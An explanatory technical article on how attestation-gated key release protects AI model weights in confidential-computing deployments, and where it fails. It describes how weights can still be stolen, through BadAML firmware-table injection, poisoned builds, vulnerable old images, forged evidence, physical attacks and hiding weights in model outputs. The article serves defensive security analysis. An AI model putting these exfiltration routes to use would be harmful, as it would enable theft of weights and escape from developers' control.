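# What attestation-gated key release cannot protect once model weights are decrypted

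## How attestation gates the decryption key

Attestation-gated key release controls which computers can decrypt a file. The owner encrypts the file and leaves the decryption key with a server, which releases the key only to a machine that presents hardware-signed evidence of the software it has loaded. The method is part of confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. Chip makers and AI developers have designed versions for AI model weights, so that a developer can run a model on servers that other people own.

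Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture, which describes how to combine them, can run the model. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, also called parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

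A thief who copies the weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that a competitor with a stolen model can reuse it, fine-tune it (train it further) or sell access to it at negligible marginal cost. A bank can block a stolen card because it runs the system that accepts cards, but stolen weights run on the thief's machines, so the developer can't disable them. Even if the developer trains a better model, the thief can still use the copy.

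Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or network, but not while a machine is computing with them. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that data in use normally sits unencrypted in memory, where the operating system and anyone with privileged access can read it. Key gating is meant to ensure that weights are decrypted only on a machine the owner has approved.

### The parties

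The model owner is the developer that trained the weights and wants nobody else to read them. The host operator runs the physical server (the host) and the software that starts and stops virtual machines on it. The customer sends prompts to the model and receives the answers. The key broker, which can be a key management service (KMS), holds the decryption key and decides on each request for it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that each party treats the others as possible attackers.

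As a running example, take a developer whose model has 10^12 parameters stored at one byte each, which makes 1 TB of weights. One byte per parameter is realistic, since NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of a 397-billion-parameter model in an 8-bit format. A customer wants to run the model on its own servers, perhaps so that its prompts never leave the building. The developer sends the customer the encrypted weights and keeps the key broker on the developer's own machine. The customer is now also the host operator, so it has the disks, the racks and administrator rights on every host, and lacks only the key.

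On an ordinary server, an administrator could read the weights, since the host can see everything its virtual machines do. Confidential computing prevents this in hardware. The weights go into a guest, a virtual machine that the processor isolates from the host. Such a guest is usually called a trusted execution environment, and it is also an attested environment because it can prove what software it started with. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version. A small security processor on the CPU generates a separate memory key for each guest, and the memory controller encrypts whatever the guest writes to the memory chips. The host can still pause the guest, copy its memory and decide which physical pages it occupies, but it never holds the key, so any copy it makes is ciphertext. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) serve the same purpose on Intel chips.

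*The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of language-model serving on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, describes how the host still launches the guests, assigns GPUs to them and, on some systems, runs the control software for the switches between GPUs. The host also carries the guest's network traffic, including the messages the guest uses to obtain the key.

### Two keys

Before shipping the terabyte of weights, the developer generates a data encryption key and encrypts them with it. The developer then encrypts, or "wraps", that data key with a second key, the key encryption key, which stays inside the broker. Cryptographers call this envelope encryption. The wrapped data key can travel with the weights because it is useless without the broker.

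With this arrangement, the broker only unwraps a key a few dozen bytes long and doesn't have to handle a terabyte of data. It also changes what a person needs to read the weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as a shift from "knowing the key" to having authorization under the broker's release policy. The policy lists accepted software, firmware versions and other conditions.

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a twelve-step procedure for this kind of deployment, the model provider defines the release policy, while the supplier of the confidential-computing software and the platform operator register the reference values for the guest, the workload and the GPU. In the 1 TB example, the platform operator is the customer. The developer would want to approve those values itself, because the customer could otherwise register a guest it built itself.

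The broker can run in several places. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a cloud provider's own KMS the most convenient, but an attacker with the owner's cloud administrator account could edit the policy there and decrypt the weights. If the broker runs inside the attested environment, the key never leaves that environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the RAND report on securing model weights as effectively requiring this for the two highest of its five security levels. Such a broker is hard to build because some guests have no persistent storage for a key. The example uses a middle option, a broker on the developer's own machine, which requires the developer to secure a connection over an outside network and write correct code for checking the hardware's evidence.

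### The release

With the encrypted weights on the customer's disks, a start-up goes as follows.

1. The host launches the guest from an image that the developer has approved. As the image loads, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of it, the measurement. Changing one byte of the image changes the measurement.
2. The guest boots and generates a temporary key pair. The private half stays in the guest's encrypted memory.
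3. The guest contacts the broker, which replies with a fresh random value (a nonce) that it has never used before.
4. The guest requests a signed report from the hardware. The report contains the measurement, the firmware versions, the nonce and the temporary public key. On AMD chips the signing key derives from fuses set during manufacture, and a certificate chain links it to AMD.
5. The guest sends this evidence to the broker along with the wrapped data key.
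6. The broker checks the signature, the firmware versions, the measurement and the nonce against its policy.
7. If every check passes, the broker unwraps the data key, encrypts it to the temporary public key and returns it.
8. The guest decrypts the data key with its private key, reads the encrypted weights from disk and decrypts them.

The GPU needs checking too, since the weights will end up there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the evidence on such a system as a pair, a signed statement from the Intel processor about the guest and a report from the GPU about itself. Writing E for the whole bundle of evidence, the release condition is:

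release(E) ⇔ sig(E) ∧ fw(E) ∈ F ∧ m(E) ∈ M ∧ gpu(E) ∈ G ∧ nonce(E) = n

Here sig(E) is true if the signatures are valid and lead back to the chip makers' certificates, and none of those certificates has been revoked. F is the set of accepted firmware versions, M the set of accepted measurements, G the set of accepted GPU states, and n the nonce that the broker issued for this request. The symbol ∧ means "and", so any failed check blocks the release. When the condition holds, the broker sends the data key encrypted to the public key in E.

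Each check the broker makes before releasing the key blocks a different attack. Without the signature check, the customer could forge the evidence. Without the firmware check, a machine running outdated firmware with a known vulnerability would still get the key. Without the measurement check, the customer could boot a guest that just decrypts the weights and saves them to disk. The public key has to be inside the signed report because the host relays the messages. Otherwise, the host could substitute its own public key, and the broker would encrypt the data key for the host.

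A fresh nonce forces the hardware to sign a description of the machine as it is when the request arrives, so the broker doesn't rely on evidence of an earlier state. Without a nonce, a customer could record a good set of evidence in March and present it again in June. The broker would still encrypt its reply to the March public key, so the recording would help only someone who had since obtained the March private key, for instance by breaking into that guest.

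Designs differ in what checks the GPU. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) analyzed the system on NVIDIA's H100 in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* and found a verifier that can run inside the guest. It follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root, checks with an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked, and compares the hashes in the GPU's report with NVIDIA's published reference values. The user can then switch the GPU to its ready state. If a deployment relies on this verifier alone, the broker's formula no longer includes the term gpu(E) ∈ G, and the broker has to rely on the measurement instead, because the measured software includes the GPU check. NVIDIA also offers a remote service that verifies CPU and GPU evidence together.

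All of this normally happens once. NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake as "typically a one-time startup event" that adds no delay to individual requests afterward. The formula does not account for anything that happens later.

### Why the guest has to decrypt

A language model generates text by multiplying its inputs with its weights, layer after layer. The multiplication needs the actual values, because ordinary ciphertext looks random and multiplying it gives a useless result. The computation therefore requires full access to the weights, inputs and outputs, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic state.

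Homomorphic encryption is a family of techniques that allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, with a result that only the key holder can read. With it, a customer's servers could run the model without decrypting it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that these techniques were not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that inference requires. If the model in the 1 TB example uses all its weights for every token (a word or piece of a word), it performs about 10^12 multiplications per token, and homomorphic encryption makes each one take far more computation. Models that use only some of their weights for each token do less work, but still a great deal. Attested hardware slows inference much less. In NVIDIA's tests of the 397-billion-parameter model, switching on confidential computing reduced throughput by 1 to 7.5 percent. Jain and colleagues cite a delay of 10 to 20 percent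 from other work, which they think is enough to keep most operators from using it.

### Where the plaintext weights lie

Plaintext weights, meaning weights in directly usable form, first appear in guest memory. The processor decrypts them with the data key and works on them in its cores and caches. The memory controller encrypts them again with the guest's memory key before they reach the memory chips, but software inside the guest still reads them as plaintext. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* also allows for temporary plaintext files, which the guest keeps in its own protected storage and deletes at shutdown.

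The GPU cannot read a guest's private memory directly, so the weights have to be moved out of that memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the usual route in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025). At start-up, the driver in the guest and the firmware in the GPU agree on session keys. The driver encrypts the weights with a session key and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU, and decrypts it on arrival. On newer systems, the connection itself can encrypt the weights, without a buffer, if both chips support it. The weights are therefore plaintext in the guest between one encryption and the next. Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch a design that avoids this plaintext stage, in which only the GPU obtains the data key and the processor passes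 along data it cannot read.

The weights go into a protected region of GPU memory, which on the H100 can take up about 90 percent of the total. A hardware firewall blocks the host from this region. The GPU's copy engines can move data out of it, but the hardware encrypts anything they write outside, as NVIDIA engineers explain in ACM Queue. The guest holds the matching session key, so software in the guest can copy the weights back and read them.

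| Place | Form of the weights | Who can read plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's disk | Encrypted with the data key | Nobody without the data key |
| Guest memory | Plaintext to the guest, ciphertext in the memory chips | Sufficiently privileged software in the guest |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe | Encrypted with a session key | Nobody in between; only the guest and the GPU hold the key |
| GPU memory | Plaintext behind a firewall on Hopper and, on the better evidence, Blackwell | Programs the guest runs on the GPU, and the guest itself by copying back |

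How well GPU memory is protected depends on whether it is encrypted or only holds plaintext behind a firewall. This memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips in the same package as the processor. A firewall stops software on the host, while encryption would also stop someone who physically reads the chips.

The sources agree about Hopper, the H100's generation and NVIDIA's first with confidential computing. Gu and colleagues report that the H100 protects its memory only with access control and does not encrypt it during operation. The design assumes that an attacker would have to open the package and probe the wiring inside, which the threat model rules out as impractical. Hopper also doesn't encrypt traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so NVIDIA assigns all eight GPUs of a server to a single guest.

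Two papers disagree about whether Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts both HBM and NVLink, but its authors could not evaluate the chip, which no cloud provider offered in confidential mode at the time. Jain and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that HBM holds plaintext weights on both Hopper and Blackwell, because the GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model and encrypting each read would add too much overhead. NVIDIA's own documents fit the later paper better. Nertney and Mandakolathur list encrypted NVLink as a Blackwell feature but make no such claim for HBM. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month (2025) mention encrypted traffic to memory only for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a card with external memory chips, and make no similar claim about the B200. A developer planning for B200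 or B300 servers should assume that only a firewall protects the weights in HBM.

It is still unclear whether Rubin, the newest generation, encrypts its HBM. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported Rubin's announcement in January, with systems due from the second half of the year. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", but that description would fit a firewall as well as encryption.

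The example's terabyte of weights does not fit on one GPU of any of these generations. Wccftech gives a Rubin GPU 288 GB of memory, so the weights alone need at least four. On Blackwell, NVIDIA's August 2025 release allowed only one GPU per guest, which ruled out a model of this size. NVIDIA's 2026 account gives a limit of eight, with encrypted NVLink between them. Jain and colleagues note that a serving system loads the weights at start-up and keeps them in GPU memory for as long as it runs, since every request needs them. A terabyte of plaintext could therefore remain spread over several GPUs on the customer's servers for weeks after the broker's single decision to release the key.

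## What a passed check proves and what it assumes

Before the broker releases the data key to the customer's machine in the 1 TB example, it verifies that a chip with a valid certificate signed the evidence and reported firmware versions that the developer accepts. It also verifies that the guest's initial memory matched an approved measurement at launch, and that the guest supplied the nonce and the temporary public key when it requested the report.

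Asad and colleagues give much the same list for AMD processors and also describe what the evidence leaves open. The approved code may be insecure, someone may have compromised the guest since launch, side channels may be leaking data, and a closed-source program may not do what its vendor claims.

The four facts also date from different times. The hardware finishes the measurement when the guest launches and copies it unchanged into every later report. If a guest launches in March and requests a report in June, the chip signs the March measurement together with the June nonce, so the nonce proves only that the signature is new. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, a general attestation architecture from 2023, a device may generate the values in its evidence long before signing them.

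An AMD attestation report contains the firmware version now running and the version from which the chip derived its signing key. The signing-key version can lag after an update while AMD issues new certificates. The host can also run older firmware, as long as it is not below the minimum version the platform has committed to. A passed check therefore shows that the firmware is new enough for the developer's policy, but it may not be the latest version.

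### Identity and behavior

A measurement identifies software without evaluating it. On AMD chips, the security processor builds the measurement one memory page at a time:

d_i = H(d_{i−1}, H(page_i), address_i, type_i, permissions_i)

Here H is the hash function SHA-384 and d_i is the running value after page i. The value after the last page is the measurement. Each step includes the previous value, so loading the same pages in a different order gives a different result. A compiler that embeds a timestamp in a program also changes the measurement, even though the program works the same. A security bug causes no mismatch, because the developer computes the accepted value from an image that already contains the bug.

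The hash leaves out some of what determines the guest's behavior. In a typical AMD start-up, it covers the virtual firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial ramdisk (a small file system the kernel starts from), the kernel command line and the initial processor state. It doesn't cover file systems the guest mounts later, code it downloads, or changes in memory while it runs.

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts et al., 2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation: the physical platform, its firmware, the guest's kernel, and all remaining software, including applications. According to the paper, deployed systems in their most basic form attest mainly the platform and the firmware. The inference server, which handles the plaintext weights, is in the fourth level.

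A developer can extend the coverage with a chain of checks. The kernel command line can contain a hash of the disk image, and the kernel can check every block it reads against that hash. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes another chain for containers (packaged applications). The host supplies the hash of a policy at launch, the hardware includes that hash in the signed report, and a policy engine inside the guest starts only the containers the policy allows. The broker also has to check the policy's hash, because the measurement covers the policy engine but not the policy.

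Even a complete chain does not cover the customer's prompts. They arrive after the check, and the inference server has to process them all.

### The five premises

Gating the key keeps the weights safe only if the machine that receives the key doesn't let them out. To reach that conclusion, the developer has to assume five things about the time from the guest's launch until the weights are gone from its memory:

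1. The approved software does not leak the weights, and the measurement covers everything that affects what the software does.
2. Nobody takes over the software while it runs.
3. Nobody outside the guest can read its memory or the GPU's memory.
4. The evidence is genuine, meaning that real hardware produced it and that it describes the guest requesting the key.
5. The people who control the image, the release policy and the keys do not misuse them.

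The conclusion depends on all five premises. For each one, the table gives a case in which the other four hold and the broker's checks pass, but the weights still get out.

| Premise | Closest thing the broker checks | How the weights get out anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The approved software does not leak | The measurement is on the accepted list | The approved image writes crash reports containing weights to a disk the host can read |
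| Nobody takes over the software | Nothing after start-up | A malformed request exploits a bug in the inference server, and the attacker runs code in the guest |
| Nobody outside can read the memory | Firmware versions and platform settings | The customer opens a GPU package and reads the memory chips |
| The evidence is genuine | Signatures, certificates and revocation lists | Someone extracts a chip's signing key and signs a report for a guest that doesn't exist |
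| Nobody misuses image, policy or key | Nothing, since the broker applies whatever policy it has | An employee adds the measurement of an image that saves the weights to disk |

The broker comes closest to testing a premise directly when it verifies the signature, but this confirms only that someone used a certified key. The broker infers that the chip did. Attackers who compromise that key, or the factory process that installs it, can forge evidence. Asad and colleagues cite research in which a software-only attack extracted the secret behind the signing keys of AMD's first SEV-SNP processors.

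The premise also has to hold for every chip the policy accepts, including chips the customer doesn't own, since a forged report from any of them would pass. The developer can narrow the policy to specific chips. AMD's reports normally identify the chip, but some cloud providers use an alternative signing key whose certificates omit the identifier.

The platform settings in an AMD attestation report show whether the guest allows debugging, whether the hardware hides encrypted memory from the host, and whether the firmware completed a start-up check against a known memory attack. A strict policy can require all of these protections, but they address known attacks, and the broker has no test for unpublished ones.

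Thijsman and colleagues explicitly assume that the platform keeps the host out of the guest's memory and that nobody can forge its attestation reports. They leave protection against physical attacks and side channels to the platform.

All five premises have to hold, so small doubts about each one add up. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of holding for the whole deployment, the chance that all five hold would be 0.95^5, or about 77 percent. The 95 percent figure is only illustrative, and the real chances depend heavily on who is attacking.

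The argument covers only the copy that the developer encrypted for the customer. The developer's own copies, such as those on its training servers, need separate protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give insecure backups as an example of how a model can leak without anyone attacking the inference system.

### Two machines with the same evidence

Suppose the customer starts two servers, A and B, with the same processor and GPU models, firmware and guest image. Both pass the check at 9:00 and load the weights. At 10:00, an attacker sends B a request that exploits a bug in the inference server and gains full control of the guest. The attacker can now read the weights and send them out over any connection B has.

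At 11:00, the developer becomes suspicious and has the broker ask both machines for new evidence. Each returns a valid signature over a fresh nonce, with the same firmware versions and measurement as before. The remaining differences, such as the chip's identifier and the temporary public key, don't help detect the attack. However strict it is, a policy that relies on this evidence must accept both machines or reject both.

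The result is worse if the attack on B happens at 8:59, before B requests the key. As Asad and colleagues point out, an attacker who exploits a guest before it requests attestation can make it commit to a public key the attacker controls. The broker would then encrypt the data key for the attacker, who could decrypt the weights on any computer with a copy of the encrypted files. The customer's disks hold a copy. The assumption that nobody takes over the software therefore has to hold from launch, before the key arrives.

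Evidence can include more than the launch measurement. *Attestable Audit* mentions Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which checks integrity while the system runs, and Intel's runtime registers, which can hold measurements made after launch. Such records may show that the attacker on B has loaded a new program, but they can stay the same if the attacker only changes data in the memory of a program that is already running.

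Thijsman and colleagues go further and try to attest what the guest will do later. The parties agree on a manifest that lists the software components, the data each component may read and the outputs it may produce. A measured agent locks the manifest, and a sandbox enforces it until the guest shuts down. On B, this would stop an attacker who controls one component from opening a network connection that the manifest doesn't allow.

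However, the guarantee depends on the assumption that the sandbox works correctly. The sandbox controls which channels exist but does not inspect what passes through them. An inference server needs a channel for the model's answers, so an attacker who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers.

### Why a release cannot be undone

Suppose the developer learns at noon that someone attacked B. It still controls the broker and can take three steps:

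- It can remove the image's measurement from the accepted list, so that no guest with this image gets the key at its next start-up.
- It can delete the key encryption key, so that the broker can't unwrap the data key for anyone.
- It can rotate the data key by encrypting the weights again with a new key and shipping new files.

All three steps prevent future decryptions through the broker. They don't affect B, which decrypted the weights at 9:00 and no longer needs the broker, or the copy the attacker has made. After rotation, anyone with the old files and the old data key can still read those files. The developer can't make the customer, or anyone else who copied the files, delete them.

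Server A keeps running too, although nobody attacked it. The customer controls the power switch, and the weights stay in memory until the guest shuts down or erases them. The developer could have written the image to contact the broker every hour and erase the weights if the broker refuses permission. This would work on A, but on B the attacker controls the software that would erase the weights.

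Updating the policy is still worthwhile because it protects against a different attack. When a developer retires an image with a known flaw but leaves its measurement on the accepted list, an attacker can launch the old image, exploit the flaw and obtain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is an attested environment). They also warn about attackers who steal encrypted weights now and wait for a way to decrypt them, such as a later compromise of the key management service. The developer can't recall the encrypted files either, so the weights stay protected only as long as the keys remain secret and the encryption remains unbroken.

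### What NVIDIA excludes

Vendors acknowledge many of these limits. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for deployments that run the model in containers, the company names six threats that its design does not protect against:

- a malicious workload image supplied by the model provider
- vulnerable inference code
- logging of prompts and answers by the application itself
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release
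- side channels
- physical attack

NVIDIA repeats the six for virtual machines in almost the same words.

In both the malicious image and the logging cases, approved software leaks, although the customer's data is the more obvious loss. Vulnerable inference code lets an attacker take over the guest, as on server B. A compromised administrator can misuse the release policy, and side channels and physical attacks let outsiders read data the guest is processing. Forged evidence is not listed separately, but a physical attack that extracts a signing key would make forgery possible.

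The design protects against an administrator who reads guest memory, an attacker who looks for unencrypted weights on a disk, theft of keys from ordinary secret stores, and standard debugging tools. NVIDIA says people with privileged access shouldn't see weights or keys "through normal platform control". In the 1 TB example, the design protects the weights from a customer who uses ordinary administrator tools on its own servers, but not from one who is willing to take the hardware apart.

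NVIDIA also says the parties still have to trust the supplier of the confidential-computing software to implement it correctly and patch it, and whoever runs the key release to enforce the policy and audit it. The parties can often agree on signed and measured builds without reading each other's source code. For high-assurance deployments, NVIDIA suggests source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds, which let a second party rebuild the software and compare the result. The broker only compares a hash with a list approved by the people who did this work.

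### RAND's three conditions

RAND (2024) sorts protections for model weights into five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The two lowest consist mostly of standard practice, such as encrypted storage, access logs and multifactor authentication. Level 3 should stop cybercrime groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. Level 5 should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could achieve it yet.

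Confidential computing first appears at level 4, and level 5 includes all of level 4's measures. The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that it was a strategic next step, even though RAND considered it "not production-ready" in mid-2024. RAND set three conditions for using it to protect weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic restated in June 2025:

1. The attested environment includes protections against physical attacks.
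2. The environment generates the key that encrypts the weights, and the key stays inside it.
3. The environment runs only prespecified, audited and signed code. In RAND's wording, this code must output only the model's response, and never the weights or their key.

The running example meets at most one of these conditions. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks from its design, and RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not protect against them. The key also comes from a broker on the developer's own machine, so it exists outside the attested environment. The developer can meet the third condition by auditing the image before approving it, but this is a lot of work because the image includes a kernel, GPU drivers and machine-learning libraries.

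Meeting all three conditions would support several of the five premises. Physical protection makes it harder to read memory from outside or to extract a signing key. A key that never leaves the environment gives insiders less to misuse, and an audit makes leaks in the approved code less likely. None of the conditions directly addresses an attacker taking over audited code through a bug the audit missed.

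RAND relies on other measures for that case, including hardware limits on how much data can leave. Level 4 requires four independent security layers and level 5 requires eight. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. For level 5, RAND also proposes storing the weights only in a specialized hardware module that can run or fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights. The hardware would enforce that restriction, so an attacker who took over the surrounding software would have no command that returns the weights. As of 2024, RAND knew of no existing implementation.

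## Approved software that leaks

The first of the five premises is that the approved software does not leak the weights and that the measurement covers everything that affects the software's behavior. The developer can be wrong about either part while every check passes.

Approved software can leak weights in four ways. Someone can plant code in the image before the developer hashes it. The image can write or send more data than inference needs. The guest can act on host inputs that the measurement doesn't cover. The developer can keep accepting an old image after someone has found a flaw in it.

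### Code planted before the hash

Measurement can detect tampering only if the tampering happens after the developer records the accepted hash. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a draft list of threats to confidential computing, includes a software registry that serves a poisoned container image. If the developer has already recorded the accepted hash and the chain of checks covers containers, the poisoned image won't match. But if an attacker inside the build system adds malicious code before the developer hashes the image, the accepted hash is that of the malicious image, which then passes the check.

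Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the build environment an especially attractive target, because code planted there later runs where the weights are decrypted. Attackers could get in through programmers' workstations, the template used to start a build machine, or the tools that the machine downloads. Their paper cites a 2016 Black Hat talk about Intel's SGX enclaves. The speakers showed that the build utilities came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have slipped malware into them.

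An attacker can also get malicious code into the image without breaking into the developer's systems. The image contains software that other people wrote and often compiled, such as a container base image, the Python interpreter and many libraries. If the attacker compromises one of those projects, the developer's next build includes the malicious code.

A valid signature doesn't prove that an image is safe. MITRE's remedy for poisoned images is to check each image's signature against the build pipeline's key, but its threat model assumes that nobody has compromised that key. An attacker who controls the pipeline may not need to steal the key, since a pipeline normally signs whatever it builds. Technical checks on the build machine also can't stop a person from knowingly signing a bad image.

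### Software that writes or sends too much

An image can also leak weights without being attacked. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program in the guest to use the weights only as inference requires, but engineers add other uses in the course of ordinary work. For example, loading a terabyte takes time, so an engineer might store the decrypted weights on the guest's encrypted disk to make restarts faster. NVIDIA's rules allow this only when the policy permits it.

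With such a cache, the security of the weights depends on disk encryption as well as memory isolation. *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (Trail of Bits, 2025) reports that LUKS2, which several confidential-computing frameworks for Linux used, is not always secure when an attacker can modify the disk. LUKS2 was originally designed for PCs and servers at rest. The attack needs write access to the encrypted disk, and in the running example the customer owns that disk. Trail of Bits, a security company, had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw. It advised users to update and verifiers to reject unpatched versions.

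An enclave can also be allowed more outgoing connections than it needs. On AWS's Nitro Enclaves, a policy file lists the outside services that an enclave may contact. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this list may be too permissive or may become outdated when the enclave program changes. For example, an entry left over from an old diagnostics tool would let the software contact a service that inference doesn't need.

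NVIDIA also wants images without unnecessary packages or interactive administrator access, and it requires separate approval for any emergency access path. Such a path may be legitimate, and the measurement would cover it, but whoever uses it can reach the plaintext weights.

### Inputs that the measurement omits

A guest receives data from the host while it boots, and some of that data works like a program. *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious host can use one of these inputs to run its own code inside a guest without changing the attestation result.

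The input is a set of ACPI (Advanced Configuration and Power Interface) firmware tables, which an operating system uses to identify a machine's processors and devices and to manage power. Some tables contain AML, a bytecode that the kernel executes and that can read and write memory. A physical server's tables come with its firmware, but a virtual machine's tables are supplied by the host, and on AMD systems the launch measurement doesn't cover them.

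Ordinary virtual machines had worked this way for years. Takekoshi and colleagues note that nobody treated the interface as a security problem, because in the traditional threat model the guest trusts the host. Confidential computing dropped that trust but kept the interface. Its designers assumed that the host could not change what the guest does if it could not write to the guest's private memory. The hardware blocks the host's own writes, but in BadAML the guest's kernel does the writing on the host's instructions, and the hardware allows a guest to write to its own memory.

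The researchers demonstrated the attack on Linux and Windows guests and described it as independent of the operating system and processor. They first presented it in *AML Injection Attacks on Confidential VMs* (2024), a talk at Black Hat Europe. More than a year later, it still affected Contrast, a product that runs each group of containers in its own confidential guest. GitLab's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) dates the advisory to March 26. The copy published by Corgea, a security company, lists Contrast's AMD platforms as affected, including the one with GPU support.

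Contrast's Intel platform was not affected. Its guest firmware records the tables in one of Intel's runtime registers, so a malicious table changes the evidence. A guest that executes the host's AML is exposed on any processor, but with this record a verifier that checks the register can detect the tampering. A developer who compared only the launch measurement would miss it on Intel too.

In the running example, the customer operates the host. On unpatched AMD servers, it could take over the guest's kernel before the guest contacts the broker, then obtain the data key the way the early attacker did on server B. The customer wouldn't have to wait for a bug in the inference server, because it supplies the tables at every start.

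### Fixing BadAML

*Reproducing and mitigating BadAML* (Meyer, 2026) describes how the Contrast team reproduced the attack on its own system and compared defenses. Turning ACPI off closes the channel, but the guest then fails to recognize multiple CPUs and PCI devices. GPUs are PCI devices, so this defense doesn't suit a machine that serves a model.

AMD's security bulletin recommends measuring the tables or sanitizing them. Measuring them is hard because they vary with the amount of memory, the number of processors and the attached devices. The developer would have to accept a separate value for every legitimate variation, and somebody would have to audit them all. Meyer adds that the mechanisms AMD points to were not ready for production on AMD systems.

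The Contrast team instead adopted the fix that Takekoshi and colleagues had proposed, a sandbox inside the kernel. Whenever AML code tries to access memory, the kernel blocks the access if the page is private. Code in a malicious table can still run, but it can access only memory that the host can already read and change.

Takekoshi and colleagues tested the sandbox on 18 cloud guest configurations from AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle, with AMD and Intel processors. It stopped the attack, and legitimate tables kept working because they accessed only unencrypted memory. Each AML memory access became 14.7 percent slower on Linux and 75.8 percent slower on Windows, but these accesses are few and mostly occur at boot. Foing has proposed a similar guard in *ACPI* for the Linux kernel itself, covering both AMD and Intel guests.

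The sandbox closes only one of a guest's channels. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Edgelesssys/Contrast package* lists another flaw in Contrast. The host could request that an agent inside the guest copy files in. A policy was supposed to limit these requests, but a mistake in its checks let a malicious process on the host write anywhere in the guest's root file system. Measuring the policy would not have helped, because the mistake was in the policy.

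### Old images that the policy still accepts

Releasing a patch doesn't remove the old image from the customer's disks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that enclave images are normally not secret, so the customer can keep and study every version. That makes it easier to prepare a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack, which uses a flawed old image to get the key.

Firmware is easier to manage in this respect because its versions are ordered, so the policy can set a minimum. This is also MITRE's remedy against an attacker who reboots a machine into older firmware. The measurements of a 2024 image and a 2026 image, by contrast, are unrelated hashes of 96 hexadecimal digits, and the broker cannot determine from them which image is newer or whether both contain the same vulnerable kernel. The developer has to keep its own record of what each accepted image contains and delete each affected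 measurement.

The attacker can pick any image on the list, so a single bad one is enough. If each of n accepted images independently has a probability p of containing a usable flaw, the probability that at least one does is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5 percent and n = 10, P is about 40 percent. The 5 percent is illustrative, and flaws in real images are not independent because the images share components. The formula is still a good reason to keep the list short.

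A developer may hesitate to delete a measurement because the broker will then reject the old image, and customers that haven't upgraded won't be able to restart their servers. For routine releases, the developer can allow a short overlap between versions. After a flaw like BadAML, any overlap gives an attacker more time, so an outage for late upgraders is safer.

### What each remedy can show

The main remedies are source code audits, independent rebuilds, comparison of compiled programs, and smaller images. Each helps with different faults.

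| Remedy | What it can reveal or remove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source audit | Leaky designs and careless handling of host inputs | Code that enters during the build |
| Reproducible build | Tampering on the publisher's build machine | Flaws in the source, and bad tools or libraries that every builder uses |
| Binary comparison | Unexplained differences when exact rebuilds fail | Flaws in the source, and subtle changes that look like compiler noise |
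| Smaller image | Risk from software that inference doesn't need | Flaws in the software that remains |

None of them retires an old image, which only a change to the release policy can do.

In the running example, both the developer and the customer need the audit, the developer to check that the image doesn't leak the weights and the customer to check that it doesn't leak the prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer and customer share ownership of the source code or publish it. Even if both are satisfied with the code, neither can be sure that the compiled image matches it. If the developer builds the image, the customer has to trust the developer, and if the customer builds it, the developer has to trust the customer.

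A reproducible build solves this problem. One party builds the image from source s with tools t and publishes the result, which has measurement m. Another party repeats the build on its own machine. If the second image also has measurement m, the two are identical byte for byte, barring a hash collision. An attacker who had altered only the publisher's machine would have caused a mismatch, so a match shows that the published image comes from s and t.

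Matching hashes from two builds don't show that the source and toolchain are safe. If the source writes decrypted weights to a shared disk, both builds will do so. If both parties use the same compromised compiler or download the same poisoned library, both images will contain the planted code and the hashes will still match. ATA Network's *Reproducible Build*, a vendor's glossary entry, says that reproducibility links an artifact to its declared inputs but does not prove that the source is secure.

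The abstract of *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a 2024 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, notes that without reproducible builds, the owner often gets reference values from a third party and cannot audit their origin. The slides conclude that any trusted software vendor could attack its users by supplying the reference value of a malicious program. A user can avoid relying on other vendors by compiling everything alone, but everyone else then has to trust that user's build.

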